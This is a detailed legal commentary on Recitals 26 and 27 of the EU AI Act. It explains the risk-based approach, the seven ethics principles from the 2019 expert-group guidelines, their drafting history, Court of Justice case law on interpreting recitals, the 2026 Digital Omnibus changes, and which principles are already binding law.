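# Recitals 26 and 27 of the EU AI Act: the risk-based approach and the seven ethics principles

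## What the two recitals say and where they came from

Recitals 26 and 27 are in the preamble of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, as amended in July 2026). Recitals give the reasons for an EU act but are not binding on their own. The binding rules are in the numbered articles that follow. Recital 26 gives the reasoning behind the Act's binding rules, which are stricter for AI systems that pose greater risks. Recital 27 refers to seven non-binding ethical principles from guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. The legislators ask that the voluntary codes of conduct under Article 95 be based on those principles.

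Recital 27 links the two paragraphs with its opening word, "While". It describes the risk-based approach as the basis of the binding rules and adds the seven principles "without prejudice to" those rules. An organisation that does well on the principles must therefore still meet the legal requirements.

### Recital 26, sentence by sentence

The text on the European Commission's *Recital 26* page has three sentences. The first gives the aim, a "proportionate and effective" set of binding rules for AI systems, and the means, a "clearly defined" risk-based approach. Proportionality and effectiveness can conflict, because a rule strict enough to reduce a danger may be more burdensome than the danger warrants.

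Recital 26 then sets out the method. Legislators should fit the "type and content" of the rules to the "intensity and scope" of the risks that AI systems can generate. Type is the kind of rule, such as a ban or a duty to disclose, and content is what the rule covers. The recital doesn't define intensity or scope. On an ordinary reading, intensity is how badly a system could hurt someone and scope is how far the harm could spread, so a moderate harm to millions of people can also justify strict rules. Because the recital refers to risks that AI systems "can generate", rules can apply before any harm has occurred.

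The last sentence lists three consequences. First, the Act has to prohibit certain unacceptable practices, such as a town council scoring residents on their social behaviour and then refusing a family a nursery place because of conduct in an unrelated setting. Second, it has to set requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applications, and obligations for the "operators" concerned. These are chiefly the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. Third, it has to set transparency obligations for "certain AI systems". For example, a chatbot on an airline's website has to make clear to customers that they are talking to a machine.

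A spam filter falls under none of the three. *AI Act* (2025), an overview by the European Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, draws the scheme as a pyramid and labels the bottom layer "minimal-to-no risk (not regulated)". That label is a little too strong, because data protection law and other general law still apply to a spam filter, and Article 4 of the Act requires providers and deployers of any AI system to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy. A system can also belong to more than one level, which the pyramid can obscure. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants can be high-risk and also require disclosure to them. Recital 26 contains neither the pyramid nor the familiar labels "limited risk" and "minimal risk".

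It also has no tier for general-purpose AI models, the models behind products such as ChatGPT, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act regulates these in a separate Chapter V and, according to the European Parliament overview, does so based on their capabilities. The recital omits them because its wording dates from the Commission's 2021 proposal, and the Council (the member states' governments) and Parliament added the chapter on models later without rewriting it. Recital 26 refers to "AI systems", so anyone who cites it on a model provider's duty is applying it beyond its wording.

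### The Ethics Guidelines behind Recital 27

In 2018 the Commission appointed the 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) and asked it for ethics guidelines and then policy recommendations. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 including industry lobby associations, compared with four experts in ethics. The group was independent in the sense that its text did not state the Commission's position.

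The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* for consultation on 18 December 2018. The draft gave trustworthy AI two components, an "ethical purpose" and technical robustness, and set out five principles for the ethical purpose. Four came from medical ethics: do good, do no harm, preserve human autonomy, and be fair. The fifth was explicability, meaning that people can understand how a system works and who is accountable for it. The group derived ten requirements from these five principles.

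The group presented the final text on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on the draft. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page summarises the text. Trustworthy AI now had three components: it should be lawful, ethical and robust. Inside Privacy (2019), a law firm's blog, identified "lawful" as one of the main changes from the draft, but noted that the Guidelines concentrate on the other two components and do not go into the legal obligations.

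The five principles became four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. These are too abstract for developers to apply directly, so the group turned them into seven requirements that apply throughout a system's life, and then into a checklist of questions. Respect for autonomy leads to human agency and oversight, prevention of harm to technical robustness and safety and to privacy and data governance, and explicability to transparency. Fairness is the basis for non-discrimination and accountability, while societal and environmental well-being is based on both fairness and prevention of harm.

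The draft's ten requirements became seven. Robustness merged with safety, privacy with data governance, non-discrimination with "design for all", and human autonomy with human oversight. Transparency and accountability stayed as they were. Societal and environmental well-being was new as a requirement, though the draft had discussed it under doing good and doing no harm.

Recital 27 has the same seven headings. The table paraphrases its definitions from ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 27 Principles for trustworthy and ethical AI*, a copy with numbered sentences. Alongside the definitions, it lists some points that only the Guidelines contain.

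| Principle | Definition in Recital 27 | Further points in the 2019 Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | AI is a tool that serves people, respects dignity and autonomy, and stays under appropriate human control | Support for informed decisions; several models of oversight, such as a human "in the loop" or "in command" |
| Technical robustness and safety | Systems cope with problems, resist tampering that would allow unlawful use, and keep unintended harm low | A fallback plan; accuracy, reliability and reproducibility |
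| Privacy and data governance | Processing follows privacy and data protection rules and relies on data of high quality and integrity | Rules on who may access the data |
| Transparency | Traceability and explainability; people know that they face an AI system, deployers know its limits, affected persons know their rights | Openness about the business model |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Diverse people take part; equal access, gender equality and cultural diversity; no discriminatory impacts or unfair biases that the law prohibits | Accessibility whatever a person's disability; a say for stakeholders |
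| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainable AI that benefits all human beings; monitoring of long-term effects on individuals, society and democracy | Future generations and other living beings |
| Accountability | None | Audits, reports of negative impacts, redress |

The fairness principle is narrower in Recital 27 than in the Guidelines, because the recital mentions only biases "prohibited by Union or national law", while the Guidelines warn against unfair bias in general. The recital also lists accountability without defining it, so a drafter who wants to know what it involves has to go back to the Guidelines.

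The legislators also renamed the expert group's seven requirements "principles" in the recital, probably because "requirements" in the Act means the binding ones for high-risk systems. The Guidelines already have four ethical principles of their own, so someone who looks there for "the principles" will find those four instead of the seven.

After the definitions, three sentences of varying firmness describe how the principles should be used. The first is that people who design and use AI models, which Recital 26 does not mention, should apply the principles "when possible". The second, and firmest, is that the principles should "in any case" serve as a basis for codes of conduct. The third is that industry, academia, civil society and standardisation organisations are to take them into account "as appropriate" in voluntary best practices and standards.

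### From an article to a recital

Recital 26 appeared in almost its present words as recital 14 of the Commission's 2021 proposal. Parliament made one change to it, adding "unacceptable" before the practices to be banned (European Parliament, 2024), and the final text keeps that word.

The ethical principles reached the recitals less directly. In 2022 several members of Parliament tried to apply them to every AI system, whatever its risk. One amendment in Parltrack, a database of parliamentary documents, would have added a recital 14a under which all AI systems in the Union should respect a set of ethical principles as well as the law. Another, from the Culture Committee and also in Parltrack, called for codes of conduct that reflect the principles and are mandatory for all AI systems. The Legal Affairs Committee of the European Parliament (2022) proposed general principles that build on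 the expert group's seven requirements.

On 14 June 2023 the full Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The position included a new Article 4a, "General principles applicable to all AI systems". Under its first paragraph, all operators "shall make their best efforts" to develop and use AI systems or foundation models (roughly, what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models) in line with the principles. The article listed six of the seven principles, omitting accountability.

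The definitions in Recital 27 are nearly word for word those of Article 4a. The recital introduces them as "according to the guidelines", but Parliament wrote the sentences. The recital lists seven principles but defines only six, almost certainly because the negotiators restored accountability to the list and had no definition of it from Parliament to use.

The article says "shall", but its second paragraph makes it less clear how far the article would have bound anyone. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems would have complied with the principles by meeting the detailed requirements that the Act imposed on them anyway. For other systems, operators could have relied on transparency duties, standards or codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations under this Regulation". The third paragraph was stronger. It would have required the Commission and the new AI Office to include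 the principles in their requests for technical standards, and the European standardisation organisations to treat them as objectives when drafting standards for high-risk systems.

Parliament's recorded aim was to set a common ethical minimum for all AI in the enacting part of the law and link it directly to the standards. The other side's aim is harder to document because the negotiators from Parliament, Council and Commission met behind closed doors. The outcome is consistent with a wish to keep binding duties inside the risk tiers. A best-efforts clause for every operator would have applied even to the maker of a spam filter, and a court might have read a duty into it despite the disclaimer. Moving the text to the preamble kept the language and removed that possibility.

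In the version that the member states' ambassadors endorsed on 2 February 2024, the principles were in recital 14a, the number the 2022 amendment had proposed. The final renumbering made it Recital 27. The phrase "best efforts" had been removed, and the instruction to standardisation organisations had become an encouragement. Parliament did get the second mention of the Guidelines that it had requested in the recital on common rules for high-risk systems. Under the present text, the European Commission's *Recital 7*, those rules should take the Guidelines into account.

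### The dispute over red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the AI HLEG, helped write the Guidelines but also criticized them. He told Klöver and Fanta in 2019 that he and Urs Bergmann of the retailer Zalando had been asked to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. Industry members then pressed to remove the term, he said, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final version.

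In an opinion piece excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the Guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" but also the best text in the world on the subject. More broadly, he accused companies of "ethics washing", or keeping an ethical debate going to delay legislation.

This account rests mostly on Metzinger and on Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, also a member of the group. Pachl named the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope as a driving force; he declined to comment. The December 2018 draft supports part of the account and complicates another part. It includes all four subjects, but under the heading "critical concerns", with a note that the members had not agreed on how far they were concerns at all. Inside Privacy reported that the 2019 text kept them as examples of critical concerns and called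 for a proportionate approach. The ban was not in that text.

The usual reply to Metzinger is that the Act later drew red lines of its own, and on some points this is right. The European Parliament's press release on the December 2023 political deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists bans on social scoring and on AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities. The result on facial recognition is mixed, because Parliament had sought a complete ban on real-time biometric identification in public places and the deal only limited police use of it. For hidden AI systems, the Act imposes a duty of disclosure. It does not cover military AI, so it leaves out autonomous weapons. Metzinger complained in *Geist aus der Flasche* (Forschung & Lehre, 2021) that the draft law had disposed of the matter in a single sentence.

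The reply also concerns the Act rather than the Guidelines. Metzinger had asked for binding and enforceable rules, and Article 5 of the Act contains some, but the Guidelines did not change. Recital 27 still gives the principles without a list of forbidden uses, so someone who drafts a code from the recital alone will not find any there.

### The timetable since July 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed that schedule. It is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and has been in force since 27 July. Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026 as the date of adoption, but the date in the Official Journal is the one to cite. The legislators said they made the change mainly because the technical standards for high-risk systems,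 the national authorities and the assessment bodies were late.

The omnibus has its own recitals and leaves the 2024 wording of Recitals 26 and 27 unchanged. It also adds an Article 4a to the Act, which allows providers and deployers to process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias. This article is easy to confuse with Parliament's Article 4a of 2023, but the two are unrelated.

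The tiers of Recital 26 therefore have different start dates. The original prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The omnibus added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, and those have applied since 2 December 2026. Most transparency duties started on 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices.

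## Using the recitals to interpret an article

Recitals 26 and 27 matter most when people disagree about what an article of the AI Act means. A rejected job applicant may cite Recital 27's transparency principle to demand a fuller explanation, and a manufacturer may cite Recital 26 to argue that its product is too harmless to fall under the high-risk rules. The weight of either argument depends on case law that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, developed largely in disputes over farm products.

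### What the Court of Justice lets a recital do

The leading judgment is *Nilsson & Ors* (case C-162/97), which the European Court of Justice decided in 1998. Swedish prosecutors had charged three people over the insemination of cows with semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a heavily muscled breed whose calves often have to be delivered by Caesarean. The defendants relied on an EU directive that barred member states from blocking semen from bulls that another member state had tested and accepted.

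The Swedish court asked whether the directive's preamble allowed an exception, since one recital said that breeders must avoid any impairment of the pedigree. The Court answered no, holding in paragraph 54 that a preamble has "no binding legal force" and cannot justify a departure from the act's provisions.

In the next two paragraphs of the judgment, the Court found no conflict between the recital and the directive, because the system of tests was itself the means of protecting the pedigree. Someone who argues that the Act's transparency rules fall short of Recital 27 may get a similar answer, that those rules are how the legislators chose to pursue transparency.

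A recital can still help to explain a rule. In the European Court of Justice's *Casa Fleischhandels-GmbH v Bundesanstalt für landwirtschaftliche Marktordnung* (1989), case 215/88, a German meat company had received aid for storing beef. The general rules allowed aid only for meat from animals slaughtered no more than six days earlier. Three temporary regulations had extended the period to ten days. A fourth did not, although a recital in its German version said it was appropriate to adapt the period. The Court applied the six-day limit, holding that a recital may "cast light on" a rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". It added that the recital was missing from all the other language versions, which is a good reason to compare several before relying on one.

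The European Court of Justice set a further limit in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), case C-136/04. German customs had demanded that an exporter repay a refund on cheese sent to Yugoslavia, because the cheese was for processing. A recital said that the refund rates were calculated for cheese meant for direct consumption, and the German court asked whether this ruled out the refund. The Court held that a preamble cannot support a reading "clearly contrary" to an article's wording, so the exporter could keep the refund if the cheese fitted one of the listed product codes. Because the limit applies only to readings that are "clearly" contrary, a recital may still help a judge choose between two possible meanings of an article.

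### The weight of the Ethics Guidelines

The 2019 Ethics Guidelines are further from binding law than the recital that refers to them, but the European Court of Justice does not ignore such texts, which lawyers call soft law. In paragraph 49 of *Nilsson*, the Court considered a recommendation on cattle that a committee had adopted under an international convention. The Court said that the recommendation created no legal obligations but could be "of use" in interpreting the convention. It found nothing in the recommendation against the Belgian Blue breed of cattle.

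In *Salvatore Grimaldi v Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989), case C-322/88, the European Court of Justice considered two Commission recommendations on occupational diseases. It held that they create no rights on which individuals can rely, but that national courts "are bound to take them into consideration", especially where they supplement binding EU provisions.

Applying that duty to the Ethics Guidelines would be hard to justify, since they are not a recommendation of an EU institution. The best reason for a judge to consider them is that the legislators cited them in Recitals 7 and 27. A judge may therefore consult them to understand a term in the Act that comes from them, but neither judgment requires it.

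### A procedure for reading an article with a recital

These cases suggest an order of work.

1. Start with the article's own words and any definition in Article 3.
2. Ask whether those words leave room for doubt. "Shall not qualify" leaves little, while "sufficiently transparent" leaves a good deal.
3. Look at context and purpose: the neighbouring articles, the structure of the Act and the recitals.
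4. Go back to the article and check that the result still fits its words. Then check it against the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is binding. If two readings survive, choose the one that respects Charter rights, such as non-discrimination, data protection and access to a court.

*Casa Fleischhandels* also illustrates the third step. The European Court of Justice had to decide whether the "quantity placed in store" included meat that did not qualify for aid. The wording alone did not settle this, so the Court looked at the aim of the scheme. It counted only qualifying meat, because otherwise a company could have made up a shortfall with any meat it had.

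In practice the second and third steps overlap, because context can reveal doubt about wording that seems clear on its own. The European Court of Justice's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026), a press release of 19 November, describes an opinion by Advocate General Laila Medina on Facebook's old slogan that it "is and remains free". An EU consumer law directive bans traders from calling a service free if consumers have to pay for it. German courts had taken "pay" to mean paying money. Medina read the word in light of the directive's context and objectives and concluded that personal data given for commercial use can also be payment. Her opinion is advisory, so the judges do not have to follow it.

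### A worked example: "safety component"

The Digital Omnibus on AI is a good place to try the procedure, because its legislators relied on the risk-based approach to narrow the term "safety component". An AI system that serves as a safety component of a product covered by Annex I is high-risk if the product also needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. According to recital 7 of the omnibus's official text, the old definition of "safety component" was unclear and could bring in more systems than the risk-based approach justified.

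Three provisions now govern the term "safety component". Article 3(14) still covers components that have a safety function and components whose failure endangers people or property. It now adds that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" such as convenience, automation or quality control. Article 6(1b) reverses that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

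A gas oven, for example, falls under Annex I and needs an outside assessment. If the oven has an AI function that suggests recipes from a photo of the fridge, that function is not a safety component under Article 6(1a), because it only adds convenience.

A second function learns when the family eats and lights the burner in advance. The manufacturer sells this as a convenience too, and it isn't meant to prevent any risk. But a fault could light the oven while a plastic tray is inside and start a fire. Article 6(1b) applies "notwithstanding" Article 6(1a), so this function is a safety component, and the high-risk rules will cover it from August 2028.

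A manufacturer who read only Recital 7 could easily get the second case wrong. The recital excludes systems intended solely for convenience or automation and ties the safety function to the purpose the provider chooses, but it omits the exception for dangerous failures. Since Article 6(1b) is clear, the recital cannot override it.

The recital is more useful for borderline cases. If the recipe function gives too short a cooking time for chicken and someone falls ill, that is, read very literally, a malfunction that endangers health. Article 6(1b) does not specify how direct the danger has to be, and the concern in Recital 7 about stretching the high-risk class supports a reading that excludes the recipe function.

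The Act may treat an electric oven with Wi-Fi differently from the gas oven. The EU's general law on electrical safety is not in Annex I, but its law on radio equipment is. Under the new Article 6(1c), an outside assessment does not count if the product needs it only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The same self-starting function could therefore be high-risk in a gas oven but not in an electric one, even though a fire would be just as dangerous.

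### How much weight Recital 26 can bear

Differences like this are part of a wider dispute over whether the Act follows Recital 26. Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that in important respects it does not, for three main reasons. First, the Act does not weigh risks against benefits, so a system's potential benefits hardly affect its classification. Second, there is little empirical evidence behind the choice of categories. Third, the categories are closed, so a system's classification depends on whether its use is listed, even if the actual risk is much lower or higher than the list implies. Ebers wants the bodies that implement the Act to correct these faults, and does not conclude that it should be repealed.

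One reply is that fixed categories give legal certainty. A company that makes recruitment software can see that its product is listed in Annex III. If classification depended on calculating the risks and benefits of each product, the company might not know its product was high-risk until an authority or court disagreed with its figures.

Another reply is that faster hiring for thousands of applicants does not make up for discrimination against a few hundred, because each person has a fundamental right not to suffer discrimination. This is a strong argument against simply adding up harms and benefits. It is weaker against Ebers's other two points, since a legislator can take rights seriously and still collect better evidence on where AI systems violate them. The Charter also allows proportionate limits on many rights, so some weighing is unavoidable.

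The wording of Recital 26 favours the first reply. It calls for a "clearly defined" risk-based approach, which sounds more like fixed categories than case-by-case assessment. The recital can still support Ebers's programme where the Act leaves a choice open, as in Article 6(3). Under that provision, a system with a listed use is not classed as high-risk if it meets certain conditions and poses no significant risk of harm. The provider has to document that assessment before it markets the system. Recital 26 is a fair argument for reading those conditions in light of the system's actual risk, but it cannot exempt a system that fails them or add the electric oven to the high-risk class.

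The omnibus gives mixed evidence on Ebers's hope that implementation would repair the Act. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mostly give Brussels more time. In her view, the problems are in the Act's design. A technical standard written for every sector may suit hospitals but be almost useless for schools, and too few bodies are qualified to carry out the required assessments. She adds that only a few leading developers can say with confidence whether a model crosses the computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which the Act presumes a systemic risk.

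Raposo is right that a later deadline fixes none of this. But she makes an exception only for the ban on non-consensual intimate imagery, which she calls "a good rule", and the new definition of "safety component" is also a change of substance. *The AI Omnibus*, a critique by the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, attacks the same law from the other side, as deregulation presented as simplification. Both sides can appeal to the risk-based approach, which suggests that the phrase settles little unless it is tied to a specific article.

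### What Recital 27's own wording rules out

Recital 27 is harder to use in an argument because the legislators qualified it so heavily. The principles apply "without prejudice to" the binding requirements, so a claimant cannot use one to enlarge a duty. The words "when possible" let a defendant easily answer that applying a principle was not possible, and "as appropriate" leaves standardisation organisations largely free to decide. If an article has two plausible readings, the principles can still play a modest role as a reason to prefer the one closer to them.

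Suppose an online shop uses AI to decide which customers get a discount, and a customer who got none asks why. The Act gives this customer no right to an explanation, even though Recital 27 seems to support one by including "appropriate traceability and explainability" in transparency. The right to an explanation is in Article 86. As Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) sets out, it applies only if the decision rests on the output of a high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Shop discounts are not in Annex III. To give this customer a right under the Act, a judge would have to delete a condition from Article 86, which *Nilsson* forbids.

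A person covered by Article 86, such as someone refused a loan after an AI credit check, can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Recital 27 may help a judge decide what counts as meaningful, but it does not entitle the person to the source code.

Someone who needs more can look to another binding rule, most obviously the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog article, describes how a mobile operator refused an Austrian woman a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand how it used her data, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. The right to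 this explanation comes from the GDPR and applies whether or not the system is high-risk under the AI Act.

Recital 27 has more influence on Article 13, which requires providers to make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. If recruitment software gives a recruiter only an applicant's score, such as 62 out of 100, the recruiter may have no idea how the software reached it. The explainability principle is a good reason to say that such a system fails Article 13. The provider still owes this duty to the recruiter, though, so the applicant benefits only indirectly.

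The two articles also have different start dates. The omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13 and the classification of high-risk systems. Article 86 is in another chapter and has applied since 2 August 2026, but whether anyone can use it yet is debatable. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply in December 2027. A claimant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

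### The first references to the Court

Two cases from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria raise these issues. Smith (2026) wrote in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that, to his knowledge, they were the first before any EU court to invoke the Act's substantive provisions, and that neither could yet succeed on Article 86.

In C-806/24 the mobile operator Yettel sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer objected that an automated system had calculated them. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions, including whether the court can demand the source code. Annex III does not list billing for phone services, so Article 86 seems not to apply, whatever the date.

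The sixth question is the closest to Recital 27. The Bulgarian court asks whether recitals 7 and 8, together with Article 95(2)(a) and consumer law, mean that lawyers or senior judicial officers "with high moral and ethical standards" must be involved when a trader uses automated decisions in a consumer contract. Article 95 concerns voluntary codes, and under *Casa Fleischhandels* the recitals cannot create a duty that the article does not contain. On the existing case law, the answer to the AI Act part of the question should be no.

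The other case, C-245/25, is a dispute between two insurers. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* explains that an expert used software, possibly with elements of AI, to prepare a report on which the court would base its judgment. Several of the Bulgarian court's ten questions refer to principles of traceability and explainability "under Article 86(1)". Those words are in Recital 27 but not in Article 86, so the court seems to be reading the ethical principles into the article.

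It also asks whether the expert's software is high-risk. Annex III covers systems intended for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help it research and interpret facts and law. EU Law Radar thinks the literal answer is no, but points out that recital 61 justifies the category by the risks of bias, error and opacity, which are the same whoever runs the program. It suggests following *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), in which the Court treated a credit agency's score as an automated decision in its own right if the lender "draws strongly on" it. The words "on their behalf" give that argument some support, since a court-appointed expert works for the court. The word "intended" counts more strongly against it, because the expert had adapted a program made for other purposes.

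Neither case has a known ruling on the meaning of the Act. EU Law Radar lists C-245/25 as pending, but the status of C-806/24 is less clear. Smith wrote in May 2026 as though the judges had yet to decide it, but the Bulgarian court had sent a second reference between the same parties in July 2025, which may mean that the first had already failed. The Court of Justice rejected the second reference on 18 December 2025 as manifestly inadmissible because the Bulgarian court had not given enough information about why it needed an answer, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026). Anyone citing C-806/24 should check the Court's register first.

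## Checking which of the seven principles are already law

A company that wants to commit itself to the seven principles should first check which of them it already has to follow, which depends on the system. For example, the Act requires human oversight for software that ranks job applicants, but not for a chatbot that tells shoppers when their parcel will arrive. Without this check, the company may advertise a legal requirement as a voluntary extra or, worse, treat it as optional because Recital 27 calls the principles "non-binding".

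### The principles and their articles

The table pairs each principle with its closest binding counterpart in the current AI Act. The last column follows the wording of Recital 27 in ai-act-law.eu's copy, except for accountability, where it follows the Ethics Guidelines.

| Principle | Binding counterpart in the Act | Systems covered | What the principle asks beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people can understand, override and stop the system | High-risk | Human control and respect for autonomy in every system |
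| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15: accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | High-risk | The same resilience in all other systems |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality of training, validation and test data | High-risk; data protection law covers personal data in any system | Good data in all other systems |
| Transparency | Article 12: logs; Article 13: information for deployers; Article 50: disclosure | Articles 12 and 13: high-risk; Article 50: chatbots, generative AI and a few others | Traceability and explainability outside the high-risk class |
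| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: checks for bias, with Article 4a on the use of sensitive data | High-risk | Diverse participants, equal access, gender equality, cultural diversity |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Article 53: a record of energy use; Article 55: control of systemic risks | General-purpose AI models; Article 55 only the most advanced | Sustainable design; monitoring of long-term effects on society |
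| Accountability | Article 9: risk management; Article 17: quality management; Article 27: fundamental rights assessment; Article 99: penalties | Articles 9 and 17: high-risk; Article 27: some deployers of high-risk systems; Article 99: any breach of the Act | Independent audits and redress for people harmed |

The accountability row needs the most care. Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's questions and answers on the Act list these deployers: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit checks or to price life and health insurance.

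The fines are uneven too. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a summary of the consolidated text, gives ceilings of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, €15 million or 3% for breaches of most operators' duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. (The Commission's questions and answers still give 1.5% for the last.) The middle ceiling applies to the articles listed in Article 99(4). Article 27 is not listed, so a deployer that skips the assessment it requires faces whatever penalty its member state has chosen. The European Union's omnibus regulation changed this only for companies that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly, which the office can fine for breaches of any provision.

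For AI in regulated products, the rule that matches a principle may be in another law. The omnibus removed machinery from the Act's high-risk requirements, and the Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation. By August 2027, it must also specify where other product laws protect people equally well, so that manufacturers can skip the matching parts of the Act.

### Literacy and bias checks after the omnibus

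Article 4 sets an AI literacy duty that applies whatever a system's risk. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. Since July 2026 they have had to take measures to "support the development" of that literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The legislators wrote in recital 8 of the omnibus that they made the change because the stricter duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened small ones most. An employer that does nothing still breaks the law, but offering a suitable course is now probably enough to comply, even if some employees learn little from it.

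AI literacy helps people supervise a system, but Article 4 does not require anyone to supervise it. Article 4 is therefore a weak substitute for Article 14 where the high-risk rules do not apply.

Checking whether a tool rejects applicants from an ethnic minority more often than others usually requires knowing the applicants' ethnicity, and data protection law generally forbids the use of such data. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to check for bias, and the new Article 4a(1) permits them to use sensitive data to do so. The provider must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, keep the sensitive data from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected.

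Article 4a(2) extends the permission to other systems and models, and to deployers of high-risk systems. The omnibus gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits. But the paragraph "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. An online shop may test whether its discount software disadvantages an ethnic group, but the AI Act doesn't require it to. If the software discriminates, the shop can still be liable under equality law.

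### What the Act requires on energy

Of the seven principles, societal and environmental well-being is the least reflected in the Act's articles, although Article 1 (reproduced in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws) includes environmental protection among the Act's aims. AlgorithmWatch (2023) reported during the negotiations that Parliament had proposed going further: companies would have had to track how much energy and other resources their high-risk systems and foundation models use.

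The final Act kept a duty for models only. According to *Energy and resource efficiency*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, providers of general-purpose AI models must record energy consumption in their technical documentation. If they do not know the figure, they can base it on the computing resources used. The documentation goes to the AI Office and national authorities on request, so the public may never see the figure, even though the European Commission describes the duty as one to "disclose" energy consumption. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk.

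None of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems concerns energy. Under Article 40(2), reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the Commission must ask the standards bodies for ways to reduce these systems' consumption of energy and other resources. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the bodies have not yet delivered this work. Providers will be free to ignore the result, because standards are voluntary and there is no underlying energy requirement to meet. SDIA, an alliance for sustainable digital infrastructure, calls the list of companies' obligations "meager".

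Article 9 is a weak basis for a wider duty. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks to fundamental rights, and the Commission counts a high level of environmental protection among those rights. But Article 37 of the Charter addresses the Union's own policies and gives nobody a personal right. Even if Article 9 did cover environmental protection, that would not readily imply an obligation to measure a recruitment tool's electricity use.

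Everything else on energy is voluntary or still in preparation. Article 95 encourages codes of conduct on energy-efficient design, but the Green Software Foundation says their voluntary nature "significantly limits their effectiveness". In spring 2026 the Commission consulted developers for a study of AI energy use, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* adds that the study covers daily operation as well as training and may lead to an energy and emissions label. From August 2028 the Commission must report every four years on whether general-purpose models need further measures, including binding ones.

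Data centres may get firmer rules sooner. The Commission has proposed a rating scheme for those above 500 kilowatts, with the first labels due in 2027 (The Brussels Times, *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges*, 2026). A consultation on minimum performance standards is open until 14 December (ManagEnergy, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). These rules would apply to data centre operators regardless of what software their customers run.

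The societal half of the principle has a legal counterpart only for providers of models with systemic risk, who must assess and reduce dangers such as large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs. The Act does not require anyone to monitor the long-term effects of ordinary AI systems on society.

### Participation and equal access

Article 10 is slightly wider than Recital 27 on discriminatory outcomes, because it covers unlawful bias and also bias that is likely to endanger health and safety or harm fundamental rights.

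The Act requires much less participation than the recital recommends. Five men from the same university could build a recruitment tool and comply fully with Article 10 if they checked their data properly. No article requires them to consult job applicants or widen the team. Article 16 partly covers equal access by requiring high-risk systems to meet EU accessibility rules for people with disabilities. A blind recruiter should therefore be able to use the software, but the provider does not have to offer it in Maltese or at a price a small charity can afford.

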